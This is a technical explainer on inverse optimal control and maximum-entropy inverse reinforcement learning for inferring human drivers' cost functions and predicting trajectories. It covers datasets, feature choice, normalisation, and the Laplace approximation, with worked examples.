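# Inverse optimal control for learning human drivers' cost functions and predicting their trajectories

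## What it means to infer a driver's cost function

Inverse optimal control (IOC) is a family of methods for recovering an unknown cost function from behaviour. A cost function assigns a number to each course of action, with lower numbers for those that a person or machine presumably prefers. Engineers ordinarily start with a cost function and compute the behaviour that minimises it. In IOC, they start with recorded behaviour, assume that it roughly minimised some cost function, and infer that function. For a driver, the behaviour is steering and acceleration, and the cost might combine discomfort, lateness and straying from the lane.

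The main practical reason to infer a driver's cost function is to predict where the vehicle will go. An automated car about to change lanes needs an estimate of where the vehicles around it will be over the next few seconds. It can forecast another vehicle's trajectory by taking a cost function learned from earlier drivers and minimising it from that vehicle's present position. A learned cost function may forecast well without describing what the driver cares about. It may also forecast well on the highway where the recordings were made but badly on a roundabout.

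### The forward problem and its inverse

*Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (Xu, Xie et al., 2019) describes a vehicle at time step t by its *state* xₜ, which is its position, heading and speed. The driver's *controls* uₜ are steering and acceleration. The *dynamics* xₜ = f(xₜ₋₁, uₜ) give the current state from the previous state and the current controls. Physics provides a good approximation of f, so it doesn't have to be learned from the recordings. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and controls. Since the starting state and the controls determine every later state, the cost of a trajectory can be written as a function C(u) of the controls alone.

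The simplest useful cost is linear:

C(u) = w₁φ₁(u) + w₂φ₂(u) + … + w_K φ_K(u)

Each φ is a *feature*, a quantity that a researcher has chosen and can compute from the trajectory. Xu and colleagues use ten, including the distance from the lane centre, the difference from the speed limit and the distance to the nearest obstacle. Each w is a *weight*, a number that sets how much the feature adds to the cost. The cost is linear only in the weights, so the features can be any function of the trajectory, including squares and distances.

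The forward problem is to find the controls with the lowest cost, given the weights and the dynamics. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, give the version that trajectory planners for automated cars solve. It adds upper and lower limits on the states and controls, and requires every state to lie in collision-free space. The inverse problem is to infer the weights from known controls. The assumption is only that people drive much as they would if they were minimising such a cost, not that they calculate it.

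Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example of a task where people cannot simply write down the cost function's weights. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state the right trade-off as a set of numbers. They observed that, in practice, engineers adjust the weights by hand until the behaviour looks right.

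### One second of acceleration

A case small enough to solve by hand has all the essentials. A driver travels at 10 m/s, wants to reach 15 m/s, and picks one acceleration a to hold for one second. The speed afterwards is 10 + a, so the shortfall from the target is 5 − a. Suppose the driver dislikes both the shortfall and hard acceleration, and minimises

C(a) = w₁(a − 5)² + w₂a²

Setting the derivative 2w₁(a − 5) + 2w₂a to zero gives the solution of the forward problem, a = 5w₁/(w₁ + w₂). A driver who cared only about speed (w₂ = 0) would accelerate at the full 5 m/s². A larger w₂ makes the driver accelerate more gently.

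Inverse optimal control works backwards from the driver's action to the weights. If an observer sees a = 1 m/s², then 5w₁ = w₁ + w₂, so w₂ = 4w₁. This driver weighs squared acceleration four times as heavily as squared shortfall. The observer can use this ratio to predict the driver's acceleration at a new speed. At 12 m/s, the shortfall is 3 − a and the best acceleration is 3w₁/(w₁ + w₂), which is 0.6 m/s² when w₂ = 4w₁. A rule that copied the recorded action would predict 1 m/s² again.

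The observed acceleration determines the ratio of the weights but not their scale, because the pairs (1, 4) and (10, 40) give the same best acceleration at every speed. The inferred ratio also depends on the assumed target speed. If the target were only 12 m/s, the same a = 1 would imply equal weights, and the model would predict no acceleration at 12 m/s.

### Why the model needs noise

If the same driver, again at 10 m/s, accelerates at 1.4 m/s² the next day, the second recording implies that w₂/w₁ is about 2.6, whereas the first implied 4. No single pair of weights makes both actions optimal, so requiring exact optimality would rule out every candidate cost function. A thousand recordings would give a thousand ratios, because drivers press pedals imprecisely and lose attention, sensors add errors, and the chosen features never cover everything a driver responds to.

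The usual remedy is the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for drivers' choice of route. It replaces "the driver takes the cheapest trajectory" with "the driver is more likely to take a cheaper one". In the form that Xu and colleagues use for continuous controls, the probability density of a control sequence u is

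p(u) = exp(−C(u)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−C(u)) du

C(u) is the cost defined earlier. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides the density by e, about 2.7. Z, the normalising constant, adds up exp(−C) over every control sequence the driver could have chosen, so that the probabilities sum to one. The name comes from Ziebart and colleagues' argument for this form. Of the many distributions over trajectories that reproduce the average feature values in the recordings, the exponential one has the greatest entropy, so it builds in no preference among trajectories beyond what those averages require.

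In the one-second example, the model yields a bell curve for a, centred on the old answer 5w₁/(w₁ + w₂), with variance 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)). The scale of the weights, which did not affect the old answer, now controls the spread. Weights of (1, 4) give a standard deviation of about 0.32 m/s², and (10, 40) give 0.10. Estimating the spread requires repeated recordings. Small weights may mean that the driver is erratic, or that the driver is consistent but the features leave out what the driver cares about.

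Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, also point out that under this model behaviour becomes nearly deterministic when the stakes are high and more random when the options are about equally good. This is plausible for driving, since a car wanders a little within its lane on an empty straight road and wanders less beside a concrete barrier.

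### The trouble with the normalising constant

Learning now means choosing the weights under which the recorded trajectories are most probable. The logarithm of a trajectory's probability is −C(u) − log Z. Without Z, and with features that are never negative, an algorithm could achieve a perfect score by setting every weight to zero, since the recorded trajectory would then have zero cost. Including Z prevents this, because zero weights give every trajectory zero cost and so make the recorded one no more probable than the rest.

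For a single acceleration and a quadratic cost, Z is a standard integral, equal to e⁻²⁰√(π/5) with weights of 1 and 4. Xu and colleagues, however, predict four seconds of driving in steps of a tenth of a second. With two controls at each of the 40 steps, Z becomes an integral over 80 variables, and trying ten values of each would mean evaluating 10⁸⁰ trajectories. Because the vehicle's dynamics are nonlinear, there is in general no formula for Z, and its value changes with every scene and every adjustment of the weights.

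Z is easier to compute when the states are discrete. Ziebart and colleagues represented the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments joined by some 900,000 transitions. On such a network, a recursion that works backwards from the destination can sum over routes without listing them. Using this recursion on a continuous state space requires dividing the space into cells, and Levine and Koltun note that the work grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A hundred values for each of four variables (two position coordinates, heading and speed) make 10⁸ cells, and adding a second car squares that number. Much of the later work on drivers avoids computing Z, either by approximating the integral near the recorded trajectory or by estimating its effect from sampled trajectories.

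### How the idea developed

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the inverse problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. His analysis covered linear systems with one control variable and quadratic costs, and it used no recorded human behavior.

Inverse optimal control was applied to people almost at once. In *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, Obermayer and Muckler (1965) asked what a human operator is optimising when tracking a signal by hand. They took published mathematical models of human tracking and used a computer to invert Kalman's solution. As in the driver example, the equations did not determine the scale of the weights, so Obermayer and Muckler fixed the weight on control effort at 1. Some of the other weights came out negative, which would mean that the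 operator preferred larger errors. They called the data inconclusive and suspected, among other causes, that the tracking models left out quantities that the operators were responding to. Missing features are still a problem when fitting costs to human behaviour.

Computer scientists came to the problem from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns to maximise a reward, the negative of a cost. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave methods for extracting a reward from observed behaviour. They also identified a problem they called degeneracy, in which many rewards, including a reward of zero everywhere, make the same behaviour optimal. As a heuristic, they chose the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Abbeel and Ng (2004) avoided this problem with an algorithm that looks for a way of acting whose average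 feature values match the expert's. They proved that the result performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own unknown reward, provided that this reward is linear in the features. The guarantee holds even if the algorithm never finds that reward, so the method can produce a competent automated driver without identifying what the human driver values.

Ziebart and colleagues then introduced the probabilistic model and applied it to over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. For unseen trips with a known start and end, the model's most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route. The best rival method that learned from the drivers reached 77.7%, so most of the gain over the fastest route came from learning the drivers' preferences, and only about one percentage point came from the maximum-entropy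 form. Unlike methods that output a single best route, the model also gave a probability for every route.

Levine and Koltun extended the maximum-entropy model from discrete choices, such as which street to take, to continuous states and controls, such as steering. They also relaxed its assumption about the person observed, requiring only that a recorded trajectory be locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it. They gave the example of a skilled driver who executes every turn perfectly on a poor route to the destination. Xu and colleagues applied the continuous version to highway recordings, first with a cost that is linear in their ten driving features and then with neural networks that compute the cost from those features.

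The problem has two names because it has two origins. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, trace inverse optimal control (IOC) to Kalman and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to a proposal by Russell in 1998. They conclude that the two fields have merged and that their names are now essentially interchangeable. When people still distinguish them, IOC tends to refer to problems with continuous states and known dynamics, and IRL to problems framed as a Markov decision process, a model built from states, actions and transition probabilities. Ziebart and his co-authors used both names for their own approach, first calling it IRL and then, in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, IOC. However, Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve IOC for learning a function from states to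 actions. Researchers who study drivers mostly ignore that distinction, so a reader can treat both names as referring to the same problem.

### Forecasting without a cost

Most current trajectory predictors do not infer a cost function. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard task as learning a function that maps observations from the last few seconds to a probability distribution over states in the next few. A neural network fits that function to a large set of recordings, without hand-made features or the assumption that drivers optimise anything. But unless its designers build in a vehicle model, the network can predict a path that no car could follow. A forecast from IOC always obeys the dynamics f, because the method searches over controls and computes the positions from them.

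Behaviour cloning, a close relative of direct forecasting, fits a function from the present state to the driver's next action. Its errors are known to compound, because a slightly wrong action leads to a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where the next action is likely to be worse. Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, argue that a cost with known features makes the learned behaviour more robust by restricting what it can be. In their simulations of an inverted pendulum, controllers from IOC handled shifted conditions and errors in the assumed dynamics better than cloned ones did.

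Results from a pendulum may not carry over to drivers, and the general evidence is mixed. Adams and colleagues report comparisons by Piot, Geist and Pietquin in which first estimating a reward made results worse when the true reward was complicated and the dynamics stayed the same, but helped when the reward was simple or the dynamics changed. That fits the logic of the method, since inferring a cost should help if the cost stays the same while circumstances change and the researcher has described it in roughly the right terms. Otherwise, it adds another source of error. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues find that direct predictors lose much of their accuracy outside the settings they were trained on, but only tests on unfamiliar roads can show whether predictions from learned costs stay more accurate.

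### What a learned cost is for

Arora and Doshi use a freeway merge to illustrate the main applications. A car on the entry ramp must reach the end of the merging lane before or after a car already on the freeway. A cost learned from freeway drivers helps the merging car predict whether the other car will slow down. A cost learned from drivers who merged successfully can replace hand-tuned weights as the merging car's own objective, which its planner can minimise using the car's own dynamics. This matters because, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes, actions that are optimal for the expert may not be optimal for a machine with different capabilities. For example, a lorry that copied a small car's braking would stop too late, but it would brake earlier if it minimised the small car's cost under its own dynamics.

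Traffic simulation is a third use. When developers replay recorded traffic around a virtual test car, the recorded vehicles don't react if the test car does something new. Simulated drivers that keep minimising a learned cost can respond. The noise model is useful here too, because minimisation yields one trajectory per situation, whereas real traffic contains many. A simulator therefore has to draw trajectories from p(u). The spread of those trajectories depends on the scale of the weights as well as on their ratio.

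## Preparing the recordings and choosing the cost features

Before fitting any weights, a researcher has to convert traffic recordings into states and controls and decide which features the cost function may contain. Mistakes at this stage are hard to spot later because the fitting algorithm finds the best weights for whatever it receives, including noisy trajectories and badly chosen features.

### Where the recordings come from

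Xu and colleagues used two sets of highway recordings. One is the US-101 part of NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US government project that filmed freeway traffic from the tops of tall buildings. They divided its 45 minutes of recordings into 96,512 five-second vehicle trajectories. The other is a private set of 44,000 trajectories that an autonomous vehicle recorded on repeated trips along one stretch of highway in Massachusetts.

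Drivers interact more at roundabouts and city junctions. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) used INTERACTION, a public collection filmed largely from drones. The team selected 113 trips across an American roundabout by cars driving freely, and 233 pairs in which one car merges into a roundabout while another is already on it. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections* (Khakpour, Li and colleagues, 2026) used the Foggy Bottom part of TGSIM, the successor to NGSIM. This part covers four intersections in Washington, D.C. during the evening rush hour. Each window normally runs from three seconds before a chosen vehicle enters the junction to two seconds after it leaves.

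The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has the most scenes of the five. Waymo's self-driving cars tracked the vehicles around them in several US cities, and the company released 103,354 segments. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) points out that the set of segments has not changed since the first release in 2021. Later versions added maps and sensor data but no new driving.

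| Data set | Recorded by | Setting | Segment length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM US-101 | Cameras on a tall building | Busy freeway | 5 s (1 s of history, 4 s to predict) |
| Massachusetts (private) | Instruments on one autonomous vehicle | Highway with curved lanes | 4 s |
| INTERACTION, as used by Wu and colleagues | Drones | Two roundabouts | Varies; for the pairs, only the time when the cars interact |
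| TGSIM Foggy Bottom, as used by Khakpour and colleagues | Cameras fixed beside the road | Three intersections with signals, one without | Median 7.9 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | Sensors on self-driving cars | Streets in several US cities | 20 s, cropped to 9 s for a prediction contest |

All five datasets include positions recorded ten times a second. Only the Massachusetts set includes steering and acceleration, which the vehicle's own hardware logged. The sets also differ in how much of what the driver could see they include. The Foggy Bottom recordings lack the state of the traffic lights, and Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that 71.7% of signal states in the raw Waymo data are missing or unknown.

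Leaving a traffic light out of the data can badly distort a learned cost. In the earlier one-second example, the best acceleration was 5w₁/(w₁ + w₂), where w₁ is the weight on the speed shortfall. Suppose that driver stays at 10 m/s, well below the target speed, because the light ahead is red. A model that omits the light can fit the zero acceleration only by setting w₁ to zero, which wrongly implies that the driver does not care about speed.

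### How realistic the Waymo tracks are

After each drive, Waymo's software estimates every vehicle's position at each moment, using sensor frames from before and after that moment. This removes jitter, but it may also smooth away sudden braking or a hesitation at a green light. To look for such effects, Zhang and colleagues compared the Waymo data with their own recordings. In January 2023 they followed driverless taxis around Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler by helicopter, filming them with an 8K camera. They checked the resulting tracks against the video by manually noting when vehicles passed 40 landmarks.

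Their most direct evidence about human drivers comes from discharge headways, the times between successive cars as a queue moves off at a traffic light. In the Waymo data, the second car in a queue of human drivers follows the first by 2.89 seconds on average, compared with 2.31 seconds in a 2005 study by Lin and Thomas, which used traffic cameras at three American intersections. For the third to sixth cars, the Waymo headways are 0.2 to 0.4 seconds longer, and the difference is statistically significant at every position. The Phoenix video is inconclusive, since its 110 headways between human drivers did not differ significantly from those in the Waymo data.

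For the driverless taxis, Zhang and colleagues compared 38 stops behind another vehicle in Phoenix with 775 in the Waymo data, and 13 lane changes with 200. After they corrected for measurement error, both kinds of Phoenix manoeuvre differed from the Waymo ones more than the Waymo ones differed from each other. They conclude that the Waymo data contain too few short headways and sharp decelerations. They also warn that smoothing may not have caused the differences, because the two sets come from different years, places and sensors, and the taxis' software had changed in between. The statistical evidence for the stops is weaker than the p-value of under 0.0001 implies, because the test shuffles 29,450 distances between Phoenix and Waymo stops as if they were independent, although they all involve the same 38 Phoenix stops.

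If smoothing removes real variation, the error will carry over into the fitted weights. In the one-second model, the variance of the driver's acceleration is 1/(2(w₁ + w₂)). Smoothing that halved the standard deviation would quarter the variance and make the fitted weights four times too large. Their ratio would not change, so the model would still predict the same average acceleration, but the predicted standard deviation would be half as large as it should be.

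### From positions to steering and acceleration

Learning a cost over controls requires the drivers' controls, which four of the five data sets do not include. Acceleration can be estimated by differencing the positions twice, but this greatly amplifies noise. If each recorded position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 cm, then at ten frames a second the estimated acceleration has an error with a standard deviation of about 12 m/s². This adds about 150 m²/s⁴ to the mean squared acceleration, which is around 1 m²/s⁴ in ordinary driving. Errors in real tracks are correlated from frame to frame, so differencing amplifies them less, but a cost that penalises squared acceleration would still be fitted mostly to noise.

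A better method is to look for controls that would have produced roughly the recorded positions. This requires a model of how a car moves, and the usual choice is the *bicycle model*. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that the tyres do not slide sideways. Let (X, Y) be the position of the middle of the rear axle, θ the heading, v the speed, a the acceleration, φ the steering angle and L the distance between the axles. In the form that Khakpour and colleagues use, with a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds, the model is

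Xₜ₊₁ = Xₜ + vₜ cos θₜ Δt

Yₜ₊₁ = Yₜ + vₜ sin θₜ Δt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜ (tan φₜ / L) Δt

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜ Δt

The quantity tan φ / L is the curvature of the path, or one divided by the radius of the turn. For a car with 2.8 m between its axles and its front wheels turned by 2°, the curvature is 0.0125 per metre and the radius about 80 m. At 15 m/s the heading changes by about 1° per step. The sideways acceleration, v² times the curvature, is 2.8 m/s², which passengers would notice. (Xu and colleagues use another version of the model, and their printed equations contain misprints: the updates for speed and heading both start from the position.)

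Recovering the controls is then an optimisation problem. The algorithm starts with a guess at the steering and acceleration at every step, runs the model forward, and adjusts the controls to reduce the squared distance between the resulting positions and the recorded ones. Xu and colleagues did this by gradient descent for every NGSIM trajectory. Their fitted tracks have a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of 0.97 m relative to the recorded positions.

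This error is large for such a flexible fit. With two free controls at every step, the model can follow almost any smoothly driven path, so the recorded positions probably jump about, or the optimisation stopped short of the best fit. Noise of that size would not be unusual in tracks taken from video. When Zhang and colleagues checked the distances travelled in their helicopter tracks, the errors had a standard deviation of 1.08 m along the road and 0.53 m across it. Punzo and colleagues, whom they cite, judged the quality of the NGSIM tracks by their jerk and smoothness. Such checks can detect physically implausible tracks, but a plausible track may still be wrong.

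After the fit, Xu and colleagues discard the recorded positions and use the fitted tracks as the data, assuming them to be smooth and free of noise. The fitted tracks obey the dynamics exactly, so the recorded driver and the model follow the same physics. They also make the task somewhat easier. The reported prediction error on NGSIM one second ahead is 0.31 m, about a third of the fitting error. An error that small suggests that the predictions were scored against the fitted tracks, in which case it measures agreement with those tracks rather than with the recorded positions.

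### Two lists of features

After obtaining the states and controls, the researcher chooses the features. Xu and colleagues describe ten in words. Wu and colleagues use four for cars driving freely, add two for cars that interact, and give a formula for each. In the table, "mean" is an average over the time steps of the trajectory.

| Concern | Xu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
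| Goal | Distance to the goal point in each of two directions | None |
| Lane | Distance from the lane centre; difference from the lane's direction | None |
| Speed | Difference from the speed limit | mean of (v − v_limit)² |
| Effort | Size of the acceleration; size of the steering | mean of a_lon² (along the road); mean of a_lat² (sideways) |
| Change of control | Difference from the last acceleration; difference from the last steering | Jerk: mean of ((aₜ − aₜ₋₁)/Δt)² |
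| Other vehicles | Distance to the nearest obstacle | Future distance: mean of exp(−min d); future interaction distance: mean of exp(−min \|s_ego − s_other\|) |

Wu and colleagues assume at each step, for both interactive features, that the two cars will keep their current speeds for one second. The future distance uses the minimum over that second of d, the distance between the cars. In the future interaction distance, s_ego and s_other are the distances that the ego car and the other car still have to travel to the point where their routes meet.

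The shorter list has no goal or lane feature because Wu and colleagues compare each recorded trajectory only with generated alternatives that have the same start and goal, and the program that generates them pulls paths towards the lane centres. The program also rejects paths that collide. The learned cost is therefore incomplete without this program, because it does not penalise a planner for leaving its lane.

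The two lists also treat other vehicles differently. One uses the distance itself, so in a cost that is linear in the features, a driver who wants to avoid obstacles gains as much by moving from 50 m to 51 m away as from 5 m to 6 m. The other uses an exponential that falls quickly with distance. With distances in metres, it is 0.14 at 2 m, 0.007 at 5 m and practically zero at 10 m.

### A worked example

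Suppose a car has been travelling at a steady 10 m/s on a straight road with a speed limit of 12 m/s. It then accelerates for three steps of 0.1 seconds each, behind another car that stays at 8 m/s.

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) | Gap (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 1 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 10.1 | 2 | 5.80 |
| 3 | 10.3 | 1 | 5.59 |

The differences from the speed limit are 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7 m/s, so the speed feature is (4 + 3.61 + 2.89)/3 = 3.5. The longitudinal acceleration feature is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, and the lateral acceleration feature is zero because the road is straight. The acceleration changes by +1, +1 and −1 m/s² from one step to the next. Dividing by 0.1 seconds gives jerks of 10, 10 and −10 m/s³, so the jerk feature is 100.

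At step 1 the cars are closing at 2 m/s, so the gap one second later would be 4 m, and the future distance feature is exp(−4) ≈ 0.018. The same calculation gives 0.025 at step 2 and 0.037 at step 3, for an average of 0.027. The feature doubles from step 1 to step 3 even though the driver has barely begun to accelerate.

The future interaction distance is less reliable. If one car is 15 m from the meeting point at 10 m/s and the other is 12 m away at 8 m/s, they will collide in 1.5 seconds. Their remaining distances differ by 3 m now and by 1 m after one second, so the feature is exp(−1), or 0.37. If both cars are instead 20 m away, one at 10 m/s and the other at 5 m/s, they will arrive two seconds apart, but their remaining distances are equal now, so the feature takes its maximum value of 1. The feature scores the safe encounter as more dangerous because it compares distances, although arrival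 times would be more relevant, and covers only the next second. A weight fitted to it may therefore not measure how drivers respond to danger.

### Scale and smoothness

The features in the example have values of 3.5, 2, 100 and 0.027. If each had a weight of 1, jerk would account for about 95% of the cost, simply because of its units. Researchers therefore normalise the features before fitting. Wu and colleagues divide each feature by its largest value in the data set, so that all lie between 0 and 1. Xu and colleagues divide each feature by its mean.

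A weight can then be interpreted only together with its divisor. If the largest jerk feature in the data is 400, the example's value becomes 0.25. If one noisy trajectory raises the maximum to 800, the value becomes 0.125, and the weight must double to describe the same preference. The mean is less sensitive to outliers, since a single bad trajectory among thousands hardly changes it. With either divisor, comparing normalised weights from two data sets is misleading unless they are first converted back to the original units.

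Xu and colleagues also rescale the controls to a mean of zero and a variance of one. Their algorithm improves a trajectory in small steps, and an unscaled step of 0.1 has a much larger effect in steering than in acceleration. An extra 0.1 m/s² of acceleration is hardly noticeable, but an extra 0.1 radians of steering (about 6°) at 30 m/s would require a sideways acceleration of more than 30 m/s², several times what ordinary tyres can deliver.

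Methods that improve trajectories in this way need the derivative of the cost with respect to the controls. The Laplace approximation, which replaces the distribution around a recorded trajectory with a Gaussian, also needs second derivatives. Many natural features lack these derivatives at some points. For example, the distance to the nearest obstacle has a kink where a different obstacle becomes the nearest. An indicator that equals 1 when two cars share a lane and 0 otherwise is worse, because its derivative is zero wherever it exists and so gives the algorithm no direction in which to change the trajectory.

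Khakpour and colleagues replace such functions with smooth ones. They replace max(z, 0), which penalises a quantity only when it is positive, with w log(1 + exp(z/w)). With w = 0.3, this is 0.21 at z = 0, where the original has its kink, and almost exactly 2 at z = 2. They also replace yes-or-no conditions with bell curves, and a difference Δθ between headings with 2 sin(Δθ/2). Headings of 179° and −179° differ by 358° in plain arithmetic, but the sine formula gives 0.035 radians, which is the true difference of 2°. Wu and colleagues need these substitutes less because their method only evaluates the features on trajectories generated in advance, so they can take a minimum without worrying about kinks.

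### Overlapping and missing features

When two features rise and fall together, their weights are hard to estimate separately. If φ₂ is always twice φ₁, for example, then w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ equals (w₁ + 2w₂)φ₁, so every pair of weights with the same w₁ + 2w₂ fits the data equally well. Similarly, if every car follows the same curve through a bend, its sideways acceleration depends only on its speed, so it is hard to tell from the recordings whether drivers dislike sideways acceleration or prefer to drive slowly.

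Khakpour and colleagues found two overlapping cost terms in their intersection model, one for staying on the lane route and one for the final heading. A car that follows the route ends up with the right heading anyway. For 96% of the vehicles they checked, they could change the weight on the final heading without noticeably worsening the fit.

The cost function may also be missing a feature. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), by Sun, Zhan, Tomizuka and Dragan, tested a courtesy feature, which measures how much a driver's manoeuvre inconveniences someone else. The test used 153 left lane changes from the I-80 part of NGSIM, 100 for training and 53 for testing. Adding the feature reproduced the human trajectories better, which the paper takes as support for the view that drivers are courteous. The result is a good reason to include the feature in a predictor, but it is weaker evidence about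 motives, because a driver who leaves room only to avoid being hit from behind would often do the same thing.

Few researchers have compared whole families of cost functions. Naumann, Sun, Zhan and Tomizuka addressed this in a 2020 conference paper, *Analyzing the Suitability of Cost Functions for Explaining and Imitating Human Driving Behavior*, which Wu and colleagues cite as an extensive study of feature selection for automated driving. Most studies, including those of Xu and Wu, start from a list of features that the researchers consider sensible and report results for that list.

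An algorithm can also choose the features. In *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection*, Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues (2024) start with a large pool of the state variables and products of two or three of them. They estimate from the data how probable each expert trajectory is, and keep the features that best predict this probability when tested one at a time. They select features before fitting the reward because, with few recordings and many features, some features will match the expert's behaviour by chance. On four simulated robots, rewards with 10 to 20 selected features led to better performance than rewards with the researchers' hand-designed features. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the selected features led to an average score of 2,110, compared with 975 for the hand-designed features and 2,901 for the expert.

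The method may not transfer easily to driving. A simulated robot's task depends mostly on its own joints and speed, whereas a driver responds to lanes, signals and other cars. A person would still have to decide what the driver might be responding to and add features describing it to the pool before an algorithm could select them. Neural networks can do some of this work, but they are less transparent.

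### The horizon and the goal

Segment length limits how far ahead the modelled driver can plan, and therefore which preferences can show up in the data. A driver who stays behind a slow lorry for ten seconds to reach an exit will appear, in a four-second segment, not to mind driving slowly. Zhang and colleagues write that even Waymo's 20-second segments are too short to show how drivers adapt over several signal cycles or a series of lane changes.

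Longer segments require more controls, 80 for four seconds and 160 for eight, and allow small errors to accumulate. If the recovered acceleration is wrong by a constant 0.1 m/s², the position is wrong by 0.8 m after four seconds and 3.2 m after eight. The researcher must also decide whether to sum the features over time or average them. If the cost is a sum, the same difference in driving style counts twice as much when it lasts twice as long, so the model's probabilities are more concentrated for long trajectories than for short ones. Wu and colleagues avoid this by averaging.

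The goal point raises a more serious problem. Xu and colleagues include the distance to a goal among their features but do not specify how they choose the goal. Wu and colleagues take the goal from the recording, as do Khakpour and colleagues when they fit their model. This is reasonable for learning weights, because it separates how people drive from where they are going. But a neighbouring car's position four seconds ahead is not available on the road, so tests with known goals overstate how accurate the predictions would be there. The same is true of tests that assume the future paths of neighbouring vehicles are known, as Xu and colleagues do in most of theirs.

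A known goal also affects the weights. If a car must travel 40 m in four seconds, its average speed is 10 m/s whatever the driver prefers, and the cost function can explain only the timing of the acceleration. Khakpour and colleagues measured this effect by varying each driver's desired speed across its whole allowed range. The position error typically changed by 0.29 m when the model was given the end point and arrival time, and by 6.65 m when it was not. Fitting with a known goal therefore provides little information about desired speed, which is one of the quantities that matter most for prediction.

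### How early errors reach the weights

A maximum-entropy model with the best-fitting weights reproduces the average feature values in the recordings, so errors in the recordings distort the learned cost function. Position noise raises the recorded acceleration and jerk, which makes drivers seem indifferent to comfort. If the recordings are heavily smoothed, both values fall and drivers seem to dislike any change of speed.

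The weights that Wu and colleagues report show how difficult it is to separate such effects from real preferences. For cars driving freely through the roundabout, jerk has a weight of 0.363, speed 0.14 and lateral acceleration 0.001, scaled so that longitudinal acceleration has a weight of 1. Drivers slow down for bends, so they probably do care about being pushed sideways, and the low weight on lateral acceleration more likely has other causes. All the cars follow a similar curve, so lateral acceleration overlaps with speed. Wu and colleagues also add an ℓ₁ penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to push the weight of one of two overlapping features towards zero.

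For merging cars, the weight on jerk is only 0.007, about a fiftieth of its value for free driving. Wu and colleagues infer that drivers pay less attention to jerk when they interact with others. They may be right, since a driver who has to take a gap cannot always drive smoothly. But the two groups come from different roundabouts, and if their largest jerk values differ, their jerk weights are in different units.

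Second derivatives are even more sensitive. Wu and colleagues compared their method with Levine and Koltun's, which uses the Laplace approximation, and found that training with the latter became unstable when the data were noisy or the features poorly chosen. The instability came mainly from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. In one dimension, the approximation sets the variance of the driver's behaviour to one divided by the second derivative of the cost at the recorded point. This makes sense only if the cost curves upwards there, as at the bottom of a valley.

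That condition can easily fail with the bell-shaped penalty exp(−d²/2R²), which Khakpour and colleagues use to keep vehicles apart. With their value of R = 3 m, the penalty curves upwards when the distance d is above 3 m and downwards when it is below. If two cars are really 3.5 m apart but the recording puts them at 2.5 m, the second derivative has the wrong sign, and the approximation gives a negative variance unless other terms in the cost outweigh it. This one-metre error is about the size of the discrepancy in Xu and colleagues' fitted tracks. Khakpour and colleagues keep their own solver stable by dropping the part of the Hessian that can turn negative, but the curvature it uses then no longer exactly matches that of the cost.

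## Fitting the weights from the recorded trajectory and its close variations

Once the features are fixed, fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable under the maximum-entropy model. This is difficult because the normalising constant Z generally has no closed-form formula. Levine and Koltun use the Laplace approximation, which replaces Z with an integral that can be computed exactly. They consider only the recorded trajectory and its close variations, and assume that the cost around the recording is a bowl-shaped quadratic function.

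### From the cost to a Gaussian

Let u be the recorded controls, a list of n numbers (80 for four seconds of steering and acceleration), and let u + δ be a slightly different sequence. The gradient g lists the slope of the cost at u in each of the n directions. The Hessian H, an n × n matrix, describes how those slopes change. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

C(u + δ) ≈ C(u) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

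and therefore

Z ≈ exp(−C(u)) ∫ exp(−gᵀδ − ½ δᵀHδ) dδ

Completing the square turns the exponent inside the integral into

−½ (δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀ H (δ + H⁻¹g) + ½ gᵀH⁻¹g

The first part is a Gaussian centred on δ = −H⁻¹g, and its integral is (2π)^(n/2) / √|H|, where |H| is the determinant of H. The second part does not depend on δ. Dividing exp(−C(u)) by this Z cancels C(u), and taking the logarithm leaves

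log p(u) ≈ −½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log |H| − (n/2) log 2π

(Levine and Koltun write the same formula for a reward, so some of their signs are reversed.)

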